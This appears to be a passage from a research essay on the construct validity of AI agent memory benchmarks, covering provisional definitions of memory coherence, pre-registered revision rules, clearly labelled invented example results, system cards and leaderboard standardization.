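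Memory benchmarks now disagree in the same way. LoCoMo is a quiz, much like a word-list test. *MemoryArena* (2026), a response to such quizzes, gives agents linked tasks over several sessions, with 4,850 subtasks in all. According to *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), an agent has to buy items that are compatible with earlier purchases, keep to a traveller's constraints, combine findings from several web searches, or reuse a method from an earlier proof. In Spencer's summary, agents are nearly perfect on LoCoMo but fail badly once memory has to guide a series of decisions.

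Neisser would probably have felt vindicated, since people want agents that can do tasks like these, but Banaji and Crowder would have asked why the agents failed. Each of the mathematics and physics tasks took an expert with a doctorate eight to ten hours to prepare, so an agent could fail one because the mathematics or physics was too hard. Chen and colleagues' shopping results also suggest that missing records don't explain all the failures. A model with the history in its prompt scored 32.8%, in the middle of the memory systems' range of 26.7% to 38.3%, and most of those differences were small enough to be noise.

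A high quiz score is poor evidence that an agent will act on what it remembers. Testers also have little reason to conclude from a failed task that the agent's memory is bad. They need experiments that are as controlled as a quiz but require the agent to act.

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) comes close to such a test. It tested BRIDGE, a search-based memory designed to be simple, which matched published memory systems on three standard recall benchmarks when all used the same answering model. The systems in HEAMS scored between 51% and 73% on LongMemEval, so *RAG in a Trenchcoat* goes too far in concluding that such benchmarks cannot tell memory designs apart. But its own results did differ by design when the agents had to act on their memories. Systems that stored short separate facts were best at applying rules the user had stated, and systems that stored summaries of longer passages were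 best at following patterns the user had only demonstrated.

BRIDGE often retrieved the right rule and then failed to apply it. Presenting the rules more clearly closed most of the gap. Much of the apparent memory failure therefore came from how the rules were presented to the agent. Koriat and Goldsmith similarly settled part of the older dispute by showing that recall was hardly more accurate than multiple-choice recognition once people were equally free to skip questions in both.

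## Using and revising provisional definitions

Companies are already choosing memory systems, but researchers still disagree about what makes a memory coherent or faithful. Until they agree, testers can wait for a theory, measure only whether memory helps with tasks, report many separate scores, or adopt a provisional definition and revise it according to a rule.

### Waiting for a theory

Borsboom's causal account of validity makes the strictest case for waiting. It implies that nobody should publish a coherence score until someone has shown that coherence is a real property of memory stores. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive for language models in general, because words such as "reasoning" can help people describe and predict what a model does even if they name nothing inside it. Freiesleben's own rule, to draw the network before writing any test, also requires waiting but is less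 strict.

There are good reasons to measure memory before its definition is settled. Theories need measurements, and physicists arrived at a theory of heat partly by using thermometers they could not yet justify, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. Also, a hospital that buys a memory system this year will rely on some test, probably the vendor's if researchers don't offer one. The best argument for waiting is that a benchmark written too early tends to contain whatever data was easy to get, and its users then learn what "memory" means from its questions.

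### Measuring only the benefit

A tester can also check only whether the agent does better with a memory, without judging whether the memory is coherent. Rathi and colleagues take this approach when they report completed actions along with cost and response time, as do He and colleagues when they compare memory systems with a plain search of the transcripts.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful example. A model answered each question twice, once with a particular memory and once without it, with the same unrelated filler in its context both times. The software that wrote the memory never saw the question. Across 60 memories from web agents and 1,157 memory-question pairs, adding a memory raised the share of right answers by 33 percentage points more on questions the memory answered than on comparable questions it didn't (95% interval 21 to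 46). Summaries helped less than the raw record. In tests of software engineering and scientific coding, even raw memories had no measurable effect.

Such results can be useful without agreement about constructs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) draws on an argument by the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen that a test that reliably predicts an outcome is valid for predicting it, even if nobody can say what the test measures.

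The main difficulty is that an agent can answer correctly even when its stored memories are wrong. In *Beyond Downstream QA*, Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 histories in which facts change, fed them to one memory system, and scored both the contents of its store and its answers. The two scores differed by 16 percentage points on average. The system correctly decided whether to create, update, reinforce or replace a record only 20% of the time, which could not be seen from its answers. Toma and colleagues designed two of their six categories to make the scores diverge, so the average gap is weak evidence about ordinary use. The results do show that the answering model can compensate for a bad record, and if a developer changes the model, the new one may not.

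According to Toma and colleagues, a guide by the company Future AGI calls it an anti-pattern (a common practice that does more harm than good) for testers to inspect the memory store directly. This view has some merit, since developers should be free to change how a system stores things. But a user who wants a false record about her health deleted has reason to care whether it is still in the store, whatever the agent's scores are.

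A memory's measured benefit also depends on which tasks the tester chooses. A record of a penicillin allergy may provide no benefit in a thousand restaurant bookings, so a developer who tested only on those and kept only memories with a measured benefit might delete it.

A tester can sometimes use a simpler measure in place of benefit, after checking that the two agree. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) uses recall, meaning whether the needed fact reached the model, as its main score. In a check on 300 questions, a small model answered none correctly without memory and between 70.7% and 74.7% correctly when it had the fact, so correct answers tracked recall under those conditions. Testers would need to check this separately for a stronger model that can guess, or for a task that takes several steps.

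### Many scores and no total

Goel and colleagues follow a third policy in HEAMS. They list 22 aims for a memory system under performance, efficiency, privacy, user control and security, name the benchmark that tests each one, and mark seven as "not covered". They never add the results together. One reason is that a system that stores nothing would score perfectly on many of the aims, because it uses no resources and has nothing to leak.

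A total would also hide a choice about how much each score matters. In the privacy test, HippoRAG 2 wrote helpful messages 94.8% of the time but avoided leaks only 28.3% of the time. MilaMem, with a check on what it retrieved, scored 70.1% on helpfulness and 68.2% on avoiding leaks. With equal weights, MilaMem's total is higher, at 69 to 62. If helpfulness counts for more than about 62% of the total, HippoRAG 2's is higher. A company that writes party invitations and one that handles medical letters could reasonably want different weights, and separate scores let each choose its own.

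However, listing aims doesn't define them, and a doubtful score doesn't become more reliable when it is reported with nine others. Goel and colleagues combine "coherence and consistency of stored memories" with reorganizing memories to help with later tasks in a single aim. A system that deletes every old address may keep its memories coherent and consistent but fail to help with later tasks. Evaluators still have to decide what the aim means before they can test it.

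### Revising by rule

The remaining policy is to write down a definition now and state in advance what would change it. Cronbach and Meehl supplied most of the reasoning for this policy, and Salaudeen and colleagues also describe validation as a cycle that no single study completes. Some researchers studying agent memory follow parts of this policy. Yang and colleagues registered their main analyses before running them, listed every departure from the plan, and labelled all other analyses exploratory. Goel and colleagues expect to refine their aims, but set no rule for when a result should change one.

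A full procedure could look like this:

1. Write the definition, give it a version number, and say why the quality matters. Decide the borderline cases, such as whether two records with different dates can contradict each other.
2. Write down predictions. At least one should name a change to the store that will move the score, and at least one should name a change that won't.
3. Register the predictions before testing, with the size of result that would count against each and the number of users, systems and runs.
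4. Test with at least two methods that are likely to go wrong in different ways, such as a program that reads the store and a task that the agent has to carry out.
5. If a prediction fails, look for faults in the experiment and then in the test. If there are none, repeat the experiment with new users, and apply the rule in the table below.
6. Publish the new version. Keep the old scores under the old version number, and run a few systems under both versions so that readers can see how the change affects results.

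| Result, after a repeat with new users | Decision |
|---|---|
| The predictions hold with both methods | Keep the definition |
| One change to the store improves part of what the definition covers and damages another part | Split it |
| The predictions hold only in some settings, such as chats but not tool logs | Narrow it to those settings |
| The methods agree with each other no better than with measures of other qualities, and the score predicts nothing useful | Retire it |

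The repeat is there because some true predictions will fail by luck. If a team registers ten true and independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of failing by accident, at least one will fail about 40% of the time.

This policy takes more work than the others, and it gives power to whoever writes each version of a definition. A company that sells a memory system could find a reason to "narrow" any definition its product does badly on. Registration makes this easier to notice but can't prevent it, so ideally someone without a product to sell should decide. Each revision also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, which is a loss to buyers who want to know whether this year's system is better than last year's.

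### Coherence, versions 1 and 2

Suppose a team starts with the obvious definition. In version 1, a store is coherent if no two of its records contradict each other. This matters because contradictory records leave the answer to the luck of the search. The team makes two predictions about methods of consolidation:

- If a method removes contradictions, the agent will answer more questions about current facts correctly.
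- Removing contradictions will not make answers about the past worse. A fall of more than ten percentage points counts against the definition.

The team generates 40 fictional users. For each, five facts change over time and two disagreements stay open, such as two doctors' views of a diagnosis. Every record carries the date and the name of whoever supplied it. A program counts contradictions in the store, and the agent separately answers questions. These results are invented:

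| Consolidation method | Contradictions per store | Current facts right | Past facts right | Both sides of a disagreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 58% | 86% | 71% |
| Keep only the newest record | 0 | 94% | 9% | 4% |
| Add end dates, and store opinions as opinions | 0 | 92% | 88% | 83% |

The prediction about current facts holds, but the one about the past fails. Keeping only the newest record cuts correct answers about the past from 86% to 9%. The team finds the old records gone from the stores, which rules out a search failure. The program has also counted the contradictions correctly, and a repeat with new users gives the same result. The fault is in the definition, which gives a perfect score to a system that has lost its records of where the user used to live and what the first doctor thought.

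By the rule in the table, the team splits the construct. Version 2 has two parts:

- **Currency:** the store presents as current only what the latest evidence supports.
- **Preservation:** the store keeps earlier values with their dates, and both sides of an open disagreement with their sources, except where the user has asked for deletion.

Without the exception, a system would lose marks for obeying its user. Each store is now scored out of five for currency and out of seven for preservation. A store with no consolidation gets 0 for currency and 7 for preservation. One that keeps only the newest record gets 5 and 0, and one that adds end dates and stores opinions as opinions gets 5 and 7. Version 1 could not distinguish between the last two.

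Some evidence suggests that a system can improve on one of the two parts while getting worse on the other. In the MEME experiments, updating dependent notes at once improved answers about the present but made answers about the past worse. *TRACE* (2026), which deals with memory shared by several agents, also uses two such scores, one for whether valid information stays available and the other for whether the system rejects invalid information.

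The team designed version 2 to fit results it already had, so version 2 needs new predictions. One could be that removing the end dates from a store will lower currency and cause wrong bookings, but won't affect preservation or the answers about open disagreements. If currency and preservation rose and fell together under every realistic method of consolidation, the split between them would have been unnecessary and the team should undo it.

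### Claims no wider than the evidence

An imperfect test can still support a modest claim. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its success is fair evidence that it can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The second claim needs far more support because it is about a construct, which a tester can't measure directly, rather than a criterion, which a tester can.

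The same percentage can lead to claims of very different widths about memory:

| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| "The system answered 80% of these 500 questions correctly" | A correct answer key and a judge with known error rates |
| "It will answer most questions about our customers' chats" | Evidence that the score predicts results on such chats |
| "It has a faithful memory" | A definition, predictions that held, and agreement between different methods |

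Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) show in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that a model's exam score can be a poor guide to its performance on real cases. They matched each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, with ten real hospital notes in which the doctor's plan involved the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 17 points higher than Llama 3 on the exam questions (71% to 54%) but 20 points lower on the real cases (28% to 48%). Across all seven models, the correlation between the two scores works out at about −0.06.

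Seven models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, and all of them are old. GPT-4 also often declined to answer when given real notes, which came with no options to choose from. Even so, nobody could have known from the exam results alone which model to prefer on a hospital ward.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a benchmark before they use it to rank models. Hospitals could run the check on their own records and publish only the result, without sharing patient data. A company with a deployed assistant could similarly validate a memory benchmark by testing several versions of its system and checking in its logs whether those that score higher make fewer wrong bookings. It could then publish the correlation without releasing users' chats.

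Until someone has done that, a claim should name the systems, the horizon, the answering model and the judge in the same sentence as the score. "Graph stores have better long-term memory than notes" is too broad a conclusion to draw from Spencer's ranking reversal. A claim that fits the evidence would be "After nine weeks of history for six fictional users, with Claude Haiku 4.5 answering and Claude Sonnet 5 grading, this graph store got 90% of answers right and these curated notes got 78%." A buyer with two years of tool logs can see from this wording that the result may not apply to her.

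Yang and colleagues set a good example by limiting their finding to questions that a model answers in a single call. They say they claim nothing about agents that act or about memories of how to do things.

### The Agent Memory System Card

Goel and colleagues offer the Agent Memory System Card for recording these details. It is a standard information sheet modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with language models. It covers the system's design, such as who hosts the data, and its behavior, with HEAMS results as evidence. It covers memory in much more detail than *The AI Agent Index* (2025), whose cards for whole agents have 33 fields, only one of which covers reasoning, planning and memory together.

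A card is only as good as the tests behind it. Readers could better judge a result if its entry included information like the following. These entries are invented, and the layout is a suggestion, not the card's own.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quality | Currency, version 2, tested by questions about current facts |
| Result | 92% (95% interval 87% to 96%, resampled by user) |
| Compared with | No memory, 21%; full transcript, 95% |
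| Histories | 40 fictional users, nine weeks of chat each |
| Answering model and harness | Names and versions of both |
| Judge | Name and version; accepted 4% of wrong answers and rejected 3% of right ones in a human-graded sample |
| Not tested | Tool logs, shared memory, longer histories |

HEAMS already records each run's full configuration, so filling in most of these fields should take little extra work. A vendor would be most tempted to leave out the row on what nobody tested.

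### Standards too early, or none

Without a common standard, scores with the same name can't be compared. Mem0 scored 57% on LoCoMo's ordinary questions in the Locomo-Plus experiments and 81% in HEAMS. The memory system may have improved between the two tests, and the teams also used different models, prompts and judges. Nobody can say how much of the 24-point difference comes from each. Goel and colleagues warn that their scores aren't comparable with published leaderboards.

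The Agent Memory Leaderboard (2026) is an attempt to fix this. Developers supply a system that stores and searches, and the organizers' platform writes and grades the answers. Within each release, every system gets the same data, prompts, answering models and judges. The second release, in November 2026, had more than 6,000 text items from 32 sources. Unlike HEAMS, it gives each system an overall rank, along with a profile of its separate abilities.

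Uniform rules remove many accidental differences, but they don't make a score valid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on tests that try to make AI systems misbehave, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. If the shared judge accepts vague answers, scores in every release will favor systems that give them.

Developers will also work to raise their scores on the standard, and some of the gain will be luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that all have a true score of 70%, with a chance error of about two points. The best result will be nearly 74% on average, and the developer will publish that score. The Agent Memory Leaderboard keeps its questions secret, which makes this kind of tuning harder.

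Keeping test questions secret doesn't help when the scoring rule is flawed. Under version 1 of coherence, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to delete every record that disagrees with a newer one, and a developer can work that out without seeing any questions. Salaudeen and colleagues call the general problem "teaching to the test", but they also point out that methods which improved results on several benchmarks at once have tended to do better on new tasks too. Pursuing higher scores can therefore be worthwhile, depending on whether the easiest way to raise the score also improves the memory. Before adopting a score, the organizers of a standard could check this by building a system designed purely to score well, such as one that keeps only the newest record, and seeing where it ranks.

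The name for what a test measures can be harder to revise than the test itself. The Agent Memory Leaderboard has a category called "Memory Governance", which covers updates, conflicts, deletion and forgetting. In HEAMS, governance means enforcing rules about what a system may store or reveal. A product could rank first in the leaderboard's category, and accurately advertise this, without enforcing any such rules. Once companies have used the term in contracts and sales pages, those that would score lower under a better definition have a reason to oppose the change.

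It seems wiser to standardize reports and records before scores, but even a standard for records can build in a judgment about quality. PAMSPEC (2026), a draft specification that is expressly not an official internet standard, defines memory as stored state that is available under explicit controls, including controls on provenance. Read strictly, this definition excludes a vector store that keeps no sources, rather than counting it as a bad memory. A more cautious standard would require every system to export its records with whatever dates and sources they have. A tester could then use the same file to count contradictions under version 1 or to measure currency and preservation under version 2.
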